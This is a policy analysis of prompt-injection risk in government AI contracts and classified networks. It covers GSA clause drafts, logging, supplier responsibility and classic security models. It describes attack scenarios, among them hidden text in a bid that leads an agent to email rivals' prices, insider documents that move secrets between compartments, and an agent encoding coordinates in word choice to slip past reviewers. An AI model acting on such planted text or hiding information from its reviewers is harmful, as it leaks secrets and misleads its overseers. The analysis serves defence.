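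The clause doesn't normally apply when a contractor uses AI only on its own internal systems, which leaves a large gap. Suppose an accounting firm audits grants for an agency and has its own agent read the applicants' files. Text hidden in one file could skew the audit, but the agency could not test the firm's agent under the clause unless the contracting officer had specifically included it. Industry had asked for such a limit. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected that the June draft could cover employees who merely used AI to draft or summarise. The complaint about paperwork is fair, but a contractor's AI-written summary can mislead an agency as badly as one from the agency's own software.

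### Records of what the agent read

The March draft required an agent to summarise its intermediate steps and identify its sources, with links and relevant excerpts. This could help an investigator trace a strange recommendation to page 180 of a supplier's bid. However, hostile text can influence the model's own summary, so the investigator also needs the original input and the tool calls.

The June draft could have made prompt injections harder to trace. It required contractors to keep audit logs "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data", according to text quoted by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement. This protects privacy, but the draft's definition of government data includes the CVs, bids and emails an agent reads for an agency. The log would show that the agent had opened a bid, but not the sentence that misled it. An agency could avoid this conflict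 by keeping the full log on its own systems, where the supplier's staff can't read it.

Retention periods are also a weak point. Both drafts required contractors to preserve logs for at least 90 days from a security incident. That works for a theft noticed the next morning, but a skewed ranking might come to light only when a losing bidder protests months later, and until then nobody would know to preserve the logs. A contract should count the period from the day the software creates the log.

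The drafts entitled an agency to ask for existing documents on a model's limitations and risks, which could include red-team results. The only testing methods they listed were for political bias. An agency that wants injection results should therefore ask for them specifically, along with the number of attempts and who wrote the attacks.

### Defence contracts and the 72-hour rule

Congress has been more explicit than GSA. Section 1512 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI that includes measures against "adversarial prompt injection". Section 1513 directs it to develop a framework of security standards for the AI it uses, and the act calls for security requirements on contractors. Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood point out in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* that the Pentagon has no set timeline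 for writing or applying these standards. Suppliers have nothing specific to comply with until the Pentagon turns the standards into contract terms.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Crovitz and colleagues want the Pentagon to make such standards a condition of its AI contracts. Their proposed conditions include clean training data, vetted personnel and secure hardware. These mainly address model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model during training, and would do little to stop a finished model from following instructions in a hostile email.

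DFARS 252.204-7012 requires defence contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) for the Pentagon to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that the Pentagon can examine them. The rule is older than AI agents, but it defines an incident broadly, as an action over a computer network that compromises information or could harm it or the system holding it. An email that gets an agent to send CUI to an outsider clearly fits this definition. A document that gets an agent to write a flattering summary is harder to classify, because no data has left the system and the original files are unchanged.

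The 72-hour period starts at discovery, so the rule does not cover attacks that nobody notices. In the Accenture case, the agent reportedly ran on a Pentagon system for two months before anyone identified it.

GSA's drafts added another 72-hour notice, with daily updates until the contractor resolved the incident. The Coalition objected that one event could trigger separate reports under the GSA clause, DFARS, FedRAMP and CISA's rules, and asked for a single trigger and a separate definition of AI incidents. Its members would benefit from fewer reports, but it is right that contractors need a definition. A good definition would include suspected injections, because an office will often have only signs of an injection, such as an odd sentence in a CV and a ranking that looks too generous. The March draft covered any "confirmed or suspected incident", but the June draft dropped those words.

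### British guidance and bans on particular products

The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI is more specific about the threat than the GSA clause, listing indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Under the code, developers should treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security testing, and should help customers assess the change, for example by giving them early access.

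But the UK code is voluntary, so a British department can enforce these expectations only by writing them into a contract. A US agency using the GSA clause has an enforceable right to test but no instruction to test for prompt injection. A contract could easily combine the two by taking its list of tests from the UK code and making them binding with a clause like GSA's.

Most outright restrictions on AI products have concerned where the product comes from. Australia banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025. GSA's March draft would have barred contractors from using any foreign AI system to perform a contract. The final clause doesn't pass foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, whose makers publish their code and training data as well as the model. According to Will, this exemption doesn't cover models whose makers publish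 only the weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

A rule about country of origin is only a rough substitute for a security test. It would exclude DeepSeek's models, which CAISI found relatively easy to hijack, but not the Google model that did worst in the Gray Swan competition. Such rules make more sense against other risks, such as a foreign government's access to the data.

### Who is responsible for each layer

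In the hypothetical tender, hidden text in Firm C's bid could lead the agent to email Firm C its rivals' prices. Any of four parties could have made this theft less likely. The model maker trained the model that would follow the hidden text, and the cloud host ran the software that would send the email. The integrator, the company that assembled the agent, gave it an email tool and let it read all four bids in one session. The agency connected the tender folder to the agent and accepted the design.

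| Party | What it controls | What it could reasonably be responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training and new versions | Publishing injection results and warning of changes |
| Cloud host | Servers and network connections | Keeping logs and enforcing blocks on outgoing data |
| Integrator | The agent's tools, instructions and filters | Testing the whole agent and limiting what it can do |
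| Agency | Files, mailboxes, permissions and approvals | Deciding what to connect and who checks the results |

GSA's March draft made the prime contractor, the company that signs the contract, responsible for all its AI providers. This gives the agency a single company to hold accountable, but most contractors don't own the model they sell. The Coalition said they often learn of a change to the model only from the developer's release notes.

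The June draft included terms meant to pass the duties down the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's requirements reached companies that might not be party to the main contract. The Coalition replied that the big model makers use standard terms that customers can't negotiate, and that they don't sign compliance statements for individual contracts. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), another contractors' association, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which contractors can download without dealing with the developer.

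The final clause keeps the prime contractor responsible but requires only "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and it passes duties down only to those that handle government data. An executive at the chip company Nvidia had argued for this limit during the comment period, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That rule works less well for prompt injection than for privacy. A company that never sees the data can't leak it, but how it trains its model still strongly affects how often attacks succeed.

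The integrator is the best party to hold responsible for the finished agent, since it chooses the model and knows which tools the agent has. If it picks an open-weight model whose maker offers no test results, it should do the testing itself. The agency should be responsible for anything it connects later. For example, if the agency gives a tested drafting tool access to a public mailbox, the earlier test results no longer apply to the system it is running.

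The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading model makers and publish a list of accepted companies. This approach would suit prompt injection well because GSA has more bargaining power than an integrator with one contract and could ask every maker for results on the same test. However, the list would need frequent updates and could shut out smaller companies that lack the staff to negotiate.

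### What the terms reward

GSA's drafts gave contractors a clearer financial reason to worry about political bias than about prompt injection. A contractor would have had to pay to decommission the AI system if the government ended the contract because the model had failed the "unbiased AI principles". Neither draft required this payment for a failed security test, although an agency could still have used its ordinary remedies for breach of contract. The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and caps decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order.

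Contract terms can also discourage disclosure. The June draft required contractors to report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours, and the final clause narrows this to material violations. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. A contractor that finds an injection could therefore lose work, while a competitor that doesn't look has nothing to report. Giving contractors time to fix a problem reduces this risk. The June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could end the contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A contract could go further and treat quick reporting of an injection as evidence of good performance.

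Some terms could weaken a supplier's own safeguards. Under the March draft, an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies. GSA probably aimed this at companies that restrict military or police uses. But a filter that blocks suspicious PDFs is arguably a discretionary policy too, and a cautious supplier might switch it off to avoid a breach. The term was part of a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring say GSA pulled back from that licence in June. Any future version should clearly exempt security filters.

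The March draft came out soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The dispute was about the Pentagon's demand to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, not about prompt injection. By excluding Claude, the Pentagon also gave up the model with the lowest attack success rate in the Gray Swan competition. Newer models from other companies may resist attacks just as well, but a buyer that excludes a supplier for reasons unrelated to prompt injection should check whether it is giving up security.

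### Whether weak security delays adoption

Crovitz and colleagues argue that poor security is slowing the adoption of useful agents. They cite CAISI's statement that security concerns "hinder adoption today" in US government agencies, and the Department of Labor's chief AI officer, who has said that agents need stronger security measures than other AI tools. They think officials without clear guidance tend to delay, so publishing good standards would speed up adoption.

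They don't think human approval can be the main safeguard, partly because it takes more work as the number of agents grows. They would rely more on limited data access, isolated computing environments, audit logs and automated monitoring, with people checking what the monitors flag.

Elad Schulman, chief executive of the AI security company Lasso Security, is more worried about agencies moving too fast. In the FedScoop opinion piece *Agencies face big risks in 2026 with AI browsers*, he warns that browsing agents have already followed hidden instructions and that many risk frameworks don't fully apply to AI. He wants agencies to test their agents continuously with automated attacks. His company benefits if agencies agree, but independent tests support his point about hidden instructions.

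Each account fits part of the government, since few US states were running agents in early 2026 while Pentagon staff were building thousands of them. CAISI is well placed to know that agencies are worried, but its statement doesn't show how many projects they delayed or how useful those projects would have been. Two of the main examples Crovitz and colleagues give of agents causing harm, the deletion of a company's database and of a Meta researcher's emails, were malfunctions that better defences against injection would not have prevented.

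The disagreement depends largely on what a standard would require. If suppliers had to prove that their models could resist every injection, no agent would pass and adoption would stop. A standard that required suppliers to limit an agent's access and test the result would meet most of the concerns on both sides. A cautious state could approve an agent that sorts benefit forms, while the Pentagon would have to slow its adoption of agents that read outsiders' email and can send data out.

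### Contract terms the evidence supports

Five requirements would address most of the problems seen in the tests and incidents. They matter most for agents that read text from outsiders and can send data or change records. They would be excessive for a tool that only drafts from files its user supplies.

| Requirement in plain words | Why the evidence supports it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
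| Let us attack the finished agent before we use it, with attacks you haven't seen | New attacks succeeded far more often than old ones against the same model | Skilled testers, computing time and a later start |
| Give us 30 days with the old and new models side by side, except for urgent security fixes | Resistance varies widely between models | The supplier runs two models, and the agency waits for improvements |
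| Enforce our limits on tools, files and recipients in ordinary software | Models still follow some hostile text after training | Engineering work, and some tasks the agent can no longer do |
| Give us a full record of inputs and tool calls, and keep it for a year | A hijacked agent can hide what it did | Storage, and a sensitive archive that needs its own protection |
| Report suspected injections within 72 hours, with the hostile text | Offices that use the same model share its weaknesses | Staff time spent on false alarms |

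The one-year storage period is a judgement, since no test shows how long an injection usually stays hidden. A shorter period could suit an office that makes quick, reversible decisions, while an office that awards long contracts may need a longer one, lasting at least until the protest deadline has passed.

The number of tests should depend on the claim the supplier wants to make. To support a claim, with 95% confidence, that independent attempts succeed at a rate below $p$, a tester who sees no successes in $n$ attempts needs

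$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Supporting a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed therefore takes about 300 failed attacks, and a claim of fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. Software can run either number easily. Most of the work is in writing realistic attacks for the agency's own documents, and the agency would learn little about other attacks by running the same one 300 times. CAISI could reduce this work by sharing the attacks it already holds for agencies to adapt.

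A contract should not require the supplier to guarantee that no injection will ever succeed. The Coalition objected on similar grounds to GSA's requirement that a model "must be truthful", because no current model can be guaranteed to be truthful, and GSA changed the final wording to "reasonable efforts". A guarantee against prompt injection would deter honest bidders and give the winner a reason to hide failures. The supplier can, however, guarantee that the agent has no tool for emailing outsiders, and the agency can check this in an afternoon.

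## Whether classified networks can safely host AI agents

A classified network has no connection to the internet, which protects every agent on it much as having no tool for emailing outsiders protects a single agent. This keeps secrets in fairly well, but it does much less to keep an agent's conclusions accurate, because intelligence staff bring in text written by adversaries every day. The protection also weakens whenever someone releases an agent's work to a network with a lower classification.

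### Which models run there

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies will work at IL6 and IL7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The stated purposes are to combine data, improve understanding of situations and help people make decisions.

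These agreements did not mean the deployments were finished. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were settling the details. It was unclear when the models would be available, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

Some commercial models were already on classified networks. Anthropic's were the first, and Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for command and control and intelligence analysis. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon began moving this work to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of it had moved, including everything in Maven (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users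 liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, so they had at least tried both models there by then. The Army also has its own tool, CamoGPT, which handles classified information on SIPRNet without web access, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

GenAI.mil is further behind. Andrew Mapes, then the acting deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, said in the spring that he wanted it at IL6 and IL7 as well as IL5. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three of the platform's model families, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, were still at IL5 at the end of August. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) had reported in July that the platform already ran at IL6 and IL7, but this probably confuses GenAI.mil with the May agreements. On 22 September, Mazol spoke of Secret and Top Secret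 networks in the future tense and gave no date.

It is harder to find out how many of the models on classified networks work as agents. In September an official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that they could not build agents or have the tool in their inbox. That seems to contradict the launch of Agent Designer, unless the official meant agents that can act in other systems. If such agents are scarce even on the unclassified network, the Pentagon still has time to set rules before they reach the Secret one. But it is already moving ahead in some areas, and in June it launched Agent Network, a project to speed up battle management and targeting.

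Outsiders can see less of the Pentagon's AI work than a year ago. Its AI office, renamed the Super Intelligence Office, has cut its public list of leaders to two people. Spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven programme, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

### What isolation prevents

An air gap would stop an attack like EchoLeak, which sent data out by loading an image from the internet. That request would fail on SIPRNet because the network has no route to the attacker's server. An agent there may still have access to private data and read untrusted text, but it lacks the third part of Willison's trifecta, a way to send data out.

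ShadowLeak exploited a route through the model maker's own servers. Running the model on servers inside the network also closes that route, because the model maker never receives the Pentagon's prompts and so can't leak them.

Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, said that with a proper set-up there is "very little risk" of classified data reaching the general internet or returning to OpenAI. His comments come from an MIT Technology Review report, as retold in The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), an article written with AI.

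Isolation also deprives an attacker of feedback. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could see what the agent did and revise their text. A foreign agency that plants text in a document bound for SIPRNet may never learn whether an agent read it or followed its instructions. Practising on public versions of the same models wouldn't reveal the classified system's instructions, tools or filters. These limits should lower the attacker's success rate, though no published test has measured by how much.

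Everyone who logs in to a classified network has a security clearance, which makes direct injection harder. The Pentagon can also log everything an agent reads, because it holds the data on its own systems and has no reason to hide the contents from a supplier. But a log must carry the same classification as the most sensitive file in it, so fewer investigators are allowed to open it.

### How hostile text gets in

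Classified networks contain a lot of text written by outsiders, and any of it could include prompt injections. Analysts study intercepted emails, foreign news, social media posts and the contents of captured laptops. They do much of this work on classified systems because the results, or the fact that the material was collected, are secret.

Files reach a more highly classified network mainly on physical media or through a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway that moves data between networks of different classification. Some gateways include hardware that physically allows traffic in only one direction. This stops an attacker from pulling secrets out through the gateway, but it doesn't affect what comes in. The gateway can check the file type, scan for malicious code and remove active content such as macros, but a prompt injection written in ordinary English will pass all of these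 checks.

Hostile material has crossed this boundary before. In 2008 an infected flash drive put malicious code on a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the code spread to both unclassified and classified systems. Hostile text would be easier to move across than that code was, because analysts deliberately import files that could contain it, and they break no rule by doing so.

An attacker could also break into the systems that collect the intelligence. In November 2026, hackers got into a network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to gather open-source intelligence. *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026) reports that the breach did not produce a classified leak, and *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a person familiar with the breach who said it had not affected classified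 systems. Both statements concern secrecy, but for an agent further up the chain, it also matters whether the intruders could alter or add to the collected material. There is no public sign that they did, but if they had, an analyst who trusts a file because it came from the CIA's own collection would have no defence.

Insiders can also plant hostile text on a classified network. Security clearances reduce the number of people who might do so but do not remove the risk. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. With agents on the network, a disloyal employee can do harm without taking anything out of the building, by saving one document with hostile instructions to a shared folder for colleagues' agents to read. The logs would then show those agents behaving strangely, and an investigator would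 have to trace the behavior back to the document and the person who saved it.

Software that moves up from NIPRNet, including code written by an agent like the one in the Accenture case, poses a related risk because it may contain a back door. A hostile document can influence only an agent that reads it, but a back door will run whether or not the classified network has any agents.

### What the classic security models permit

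Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem fifty years ago. In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the US research organisation MITRE, wrote a mathematical model of how one computer could hold secrets at several levels. They gave every program and every file a label with two parts: a level $\ell$, such as Secret, and a set of compartments $C$, such as the names of particular intelligence programmes. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments:

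$$(\ell_1, C_1) \succeq (\ell_2, C_2) \iff \ell_1 \geq \ell_2 \text{ and } C_1 \supseteq C_2.$$

A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's. People usually shorten this to "no read up, no write down". A Secret program can therefore read an unclassified web page, but it can't write even harmless data to an unclassified file, because the data might include a secret.

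Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, pointed out a few years later that these rules don't protect the accuracy of information. He gave programs and files a second label, $I$, for integrity, meaning how far someone can trust them not to be false or tampered with. His strict version reverses the rules, so a program $s$ may read a file $f$ only if $I(f) \geq I(s)$, and may write to it only if $I(s) \geq I(f)$. This keeps unreliable material out of trusted programs and files.

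An analyst on SIPRNet might ask an agent whether a foreign naval squadron is about to leave port. The agent would read Secret reports and a batch of public social media posts that collectors have copied from the internet onto the network. One post, from an account run by the foreign navy, could contain text meant to make any AI system describe ammunition loading as part of a routine exercise.

| What the agent does | Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
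|---|---|---|
| Reads the public post | Allowed | Forbidden, because a stranger's post is less reliable than the agent |
| Reads the Secret reports | Allowed | Allowed, if they are at least as reliable as the agent |
| Writes a Secret assessment | Allowed | Allowed, if the assessment ranks no higher than the agent |
| Sends a summary to an unclassified network | Forbidden | Allowed, if the destination ranks no higher than the agent |

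The attack can succeed without breaking any Bell–LaPadula rule. The agent reads material at a lower classification, writes at its own level and leaks nothing, but the analyst still receives an assessment that the foreign navy helped to write. An accreditor who checked only for secrecy would find no violation.

Biba's rule would stop the attack at the first step, but an agent that may not read anything an adversary wrote is of little use for intelligence. Human analysts read such material all the time and judge its source, though adversaries sometimes deceive them, as they did long before language models. An agent differs in that the source can influence how it carries out the task as well as its conclusions about ships.

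Biba also described a gentler rule, the low-water mark. A program may read unreliable material, but its own integrity then falls to the level of the least reliable thing it has read:

$$I(s) \leftarrow \min\big(I(s), I(f)\big).$$

After reading the post, the naval agent could still write notes for the analyst, but it could no longer write to a trusted database or redirect a satellite. The idea is very close to the privilege-drop rule, and the source labels in CaMeL do something similar for individual values. It also shares the privilege-drop rule's drawback, because an intelligence agent reads so much unreliable material that its integrity level would drop almost at once, unless the office used a fresh session for each source and had an analyst or ordinary software combine the results.

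### Leaks between compartments

Mehta worries less about the internet than about other parts of the Pentagon. He gave the example of a model that has access to a human source's name and reveals it to a department that isn't supposed to know it. An air gap doesn't prevent this, because both departments may be on the same side of it. Compartments often share a network, and software access rules keep them apart.

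Under the Bell-LaPadula model, a shared agent that has read files from compartments A and B must carry both in its label, and so must everything it writes. Someone cleared for only A may not read its answers, even when they contain nothing from B. To make the agent useful to people cleared for only one compartment, an office has to exempt it from the rule and trust it to leave out whatever each reader isn't cleared to see. A language model then decides what to leave out, and hostile text can influence that decision.

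A prompt injection could move information between compartments of a classified network without any outside connection. For example, an insider with access to compartment A could save a document there with hidden instructions for any agent that reads it to add background on a particular source to a shared folder in A. A colleague with access to both A and compartment B later has an agent summarise the document. The agent can open files in B because the colleague can. If the software also lets it write to the folder in A, the agent could copy information about the source from B to where the insider can read it.

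Agencies can avoid most of this by giving each session its user's permissions, limited to one compartment at a time, and by not letting sessions share memory. These limits remove a considerable benefit, because officials want AI on these networks partly to connect facts stored in separate places, and people would have to make connections between compartments themselves.

Training a model on classified data makes it much harder to keep compartments separate. At present, generative models on classified systems answer questions about the data they see but don't learn from it. The Daily Perspective reports that the Pentagon plans to have companies train military versions on classified information. A file system can stop a user from opening a particular document, but nobody can attach a compartment label to part of a trained model, because what it learned from one file is spread through the same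 parameters as everything else. Under Bell–LaPadula, the model should carry the combined label of all its training data, which could leave very few people with the clearances to use it. If secrets are kept in searchable files and out of the training data, ordinary software can check each request.

The Pentagon intends to keep ownership of the data and to first test models trained on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. Those tests are meant to measure the models' accuracy and effectiveness, not whether a model would reveal a secret to someone not authorized to know it.

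### Where release reopens the leak

A network that fully obeyed the Bell–LaPadula model would never send information to a lower classification level. Much intelligence would then be useless, because commanders need to warn units that lack access to it and governments need to share information with allies. The model therefore allows "trusted subjects", programs that may send information to a lower level because someone has established that they will not misuse the exception. In practice, a cross-domain solution serves as the trusted subject, often together with a person who reviews each release.

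In the naval example, the analyst asks the agent to draft an unclassified warning to a merchant fleet. Hidden text in the social media post could lead the agent to include a detail that reveals how the United States knows about the ammunition. The reviewer might notice the detail, and the gateway might detect it if it contains a word on its list. But a detail can give away a source without looking secret, and neither the reviewer nor the gateway has a full record of what the agent has read.

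A careful attacker could try to make an agent hide information in its choice of words. A position on the Earth's surface to within about 100 metres takes 36 bits, so the agent could encode one by choosing between two equally natural phrasings in 36 places. A reviewer therefore can't prove that a document contains no secrets by reading it. No public account describes an agent doing this on a government network, and the attacker would have to get the model to follow complicated instructions and then obtain the released text.

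Restricting the format is a stronger defence. If the release is a form with five fields, each with four permitted values, it can carry at most ten bits of information, however the agent fills it in. A fleet warning could fit such a form, but a ten-page assessment for an ally could not, so a person should write the assessment from the sources or at least draft it without the agent's help.

The Pentagon is also starting to use AI to decide what is secret. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on a memo of 5 October that orders a small trial within six months, using the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials now make.

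Every rule in Bell and LaPadula's model depends on correct labels. If hostile text in a file could cause the software to label the file, or a summary of it, as unclassified, the gateway would release the secret while following its rules. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about the risks or which models the pilot will use.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the pilot's automation could help because people already mislabel a great deal. He thinks most of the information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he also sees risks. Automation could multiply errors faster, and an adversary might be able to get wrongly released material from an ally with weaker security. Faster declassification could also help someone piece together a secret from fragments that are harmless on their own. His comments concern ordinary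 mistakes. A deliberate attack would be worse, because an attacker would target the few files where a mistake matters. A sensible compromise would let the software raise a classification on its own but require a person to lower one.

### The Mythos test

Accounts emerged in June 2026 of a test in which Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, examined classified US systems. The accounts differ on what it achieved.

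Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. On 23 June, an official speaking anonymously to the Associated Press confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together. The official said it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

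Finding vulnerabilities is a much weaker result than exploiting them, and "certain vulnerabilities" is narrower than "almost all" systems. The official's version is safer to rely on, because Warner was passing on what someone else had told him and mentioned the test only briefly. The official's account doesn't directly contradict his, however, since it leaves open whether the model later exploited the flaws and how many systems had them.

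Neither account involves prompt injection or establishes where the model started. If the testers gave it a connection inside the network, as seems likely for an isolated system, the test doesn't show whether an outsider could cross the air gap.

Prompt injection is a risk on classified networks that rely on the air gap alone. Isolation keeps attackers away from software flaws but doesn't remove them, and a hijacked agent would already be inside the network. David C advises limiting agents with ordinary software, but the permission checks and access rules on a classified network are themselves software that may have flaws. An agent that only searches and summarises has little opportunity to exploit them, while one that can write and run code has much more. As models improve at hacking, a successful injection could give the attacker a capable hacking tool inside the network.

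The same ability helps defenders. The NSA has experimentally used versions of Mythos to test the US military's own defences, officials said in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Michael wants to find and patch flaws before adversaries gain the same tools. In Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers*, Jackson Reed, founder of the start-up Barding Defense, argues that automatic patching won't be enough. He says that Claude Opus 4.6 can find and fix flaws but misses lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one machine to the next. Reed is developing a product to fill that gap, so he has an interest in the claim. Even so, a hijacked agent that uses its valid permissions to go from folder to folder could look a lot like lateral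 movement, and no patch would stop it.

### Slower updates and fewer outside tests

A long wait for approval can leave a network with models that are easier to attack. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in the summer that authorization can take up to two years and that models may be out of date before anyone can use them. Even for unclassified work, ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil only after months of security testing, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

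A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, but did not say on which network. This is compatible with the claim that updates are slow if adding a new version of an approved model is quick and approving a new system is slow, as the Pentagon's separate rules for models and infrastructure would suggest. Slow updates are therefore more a choice than a fixed property of classified networks, though skipping tests to gain speed would create a different problem.

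A shortage of computing power may be harder to overcome. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said it scares him that AI "is getting put into everything", mainly because there isn't enough capacity. He wants models of the right size for each job. A classified network needs its own hardware and can't use commercial data centres when demand is high, which will push offices towards smaller models. Anthropic's smaller models were easier to attack in the Gray Swan competition, so offices that choose a smaller model to save computing power should keep a larger one for reading adversaries' text.

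Independent researchers find many of the flaws in commercial AI products, including EchoLeak, but they can't test agents on SIPRNet without a clearance and an invitation. The Pentagon could get some of the same scrutiny by building an unclassified copy of a classified agent, with the same model, tools and filters but invented records, and letting outside red teams attack it. These tests would miss flaws that depend on the real data, but they would expose most weaknesses in the design.

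Openness about who is in charge matters too. A former US military official told Vincent that without transparency there is "a real risk of AI being misused or misapplied". The risk of helping adversaries is a good reason to withhold a classified agent's instructions and tool list, but a weak reason to withhold the name of the official responsible for it, which the Pentagon used to publish.

### What officials and critics want

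Michael's main argument for the May agreements is that the Pentagon should not depend on one supplier. His concern was that a supplier might fall behind or refuse certain uses, but using several models also offers some protection against prompt injection, since a weakness in one model won't always exist in another. An office could have two companies' models assess the same files and investigate when they disagree. But attacks that succeed against a resistant model often work on others too, so one well-made document could mislead both.

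In Foreign Policy in Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, defence policy writer Michael Aaron Cody argues that the danger comes from users' habits, because people confide in conversational software, grow careless as it becomes routine, and gather scattered information in one place. He thinks training and accreditation can't control the behaviour of millions of users. He also warns that allies may hesitate to share intelligence with a country whose systems they don't trust.

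Cody's argument is about GenAI.mil at IL5. It is weaker for classified networks, which have fewer users and stricter rules, and where an approved tool may keep people from secretly using an unapproved one. The point about allies applies best to classified networks. A partner whose intelligence enters a US system has no control over which agents read it, and a skewed US assessment can return to that partner as if it were independent confirmation.

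AI Now goes further and opposes any use of agents in national security. But intelligence services collect far more than people can read, and leaving a warning unread does harm too. Isolation also addresses theft, which is a large part of AI Now's concern. It doesn't address the group's narrower objection to using unchecked output in security decisions, because an air gap doesn't make an assessment more accurate.

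### Sorting uses by risk

The danger on a classified network depends mostly on what people do with the agent's output. Four common uses carry increasing risk.

| Use | Example | What hostile text could do without a leak | A reasonable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find every report that mentions a ship | Hide a document or push it up the list | Show the originals, and keep ordinary keyword search available |
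| Summary | Condense fifty intercepted messages | Distort one message, or all fifty if the model reads them together | Use a separate session for each source, with links to the passages |
| Drafting | Write a first version of an assessment | Put a false premise into a document that others will reuse | The author checks the main claims against the sources |
| Action | Redirect a drone or cut off a server | Cause harm before anyone has read anything | A fixed list of actions, with approval based on separate evidence |

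The risk also depends on where the text comes from. Searching the Pentagon's own manuals is safer than searching captured hard drives, and an agent that summarises only finished Secret reports is exposed mainly to insiders and to errors already in those reports. An office could start with search over internal documents and move to adversaries' material after testing the agent with planted text. Read strictly, the Five Eyes agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would exclude all four uses, because classified information is sensitive by definition.

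Using agents to draft intelligence assessments deserves more caution than it usually gets, because people reuse assessments for years and later authors cite them without returning to the original intercepts. Suppose a foreign navy's post leads an agent to wrongly describe the loading of ammunition as routine. An agent that reads the report next month will find that claim in a Secret document by a trusted colleague. The claim now has a better integrity label than the post deserved, and deleting the post won't remove it from the report. Offices can limit this risk by recording which sources an agent read for each draft, so that they can find and correct every later document if a source turns out to be hostile.

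Targeting is the hardest case. Maven already helps to analyse intelligence and suggest targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran, according to the New York Times. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer tool that has prompted concern about how the military will govern such agents. An adversary has a strong incentive to plant text that makes a decoy look valuable or a headquarters look like a clinic. A commander still decides in principle, but one who receives options within seconds has no time to read the intercepts behind them. The software could at least show whether an option depends on a single source and whether an adversary could have written that source. A commander who sees both warnings would know to ask for a photograph before deciding.
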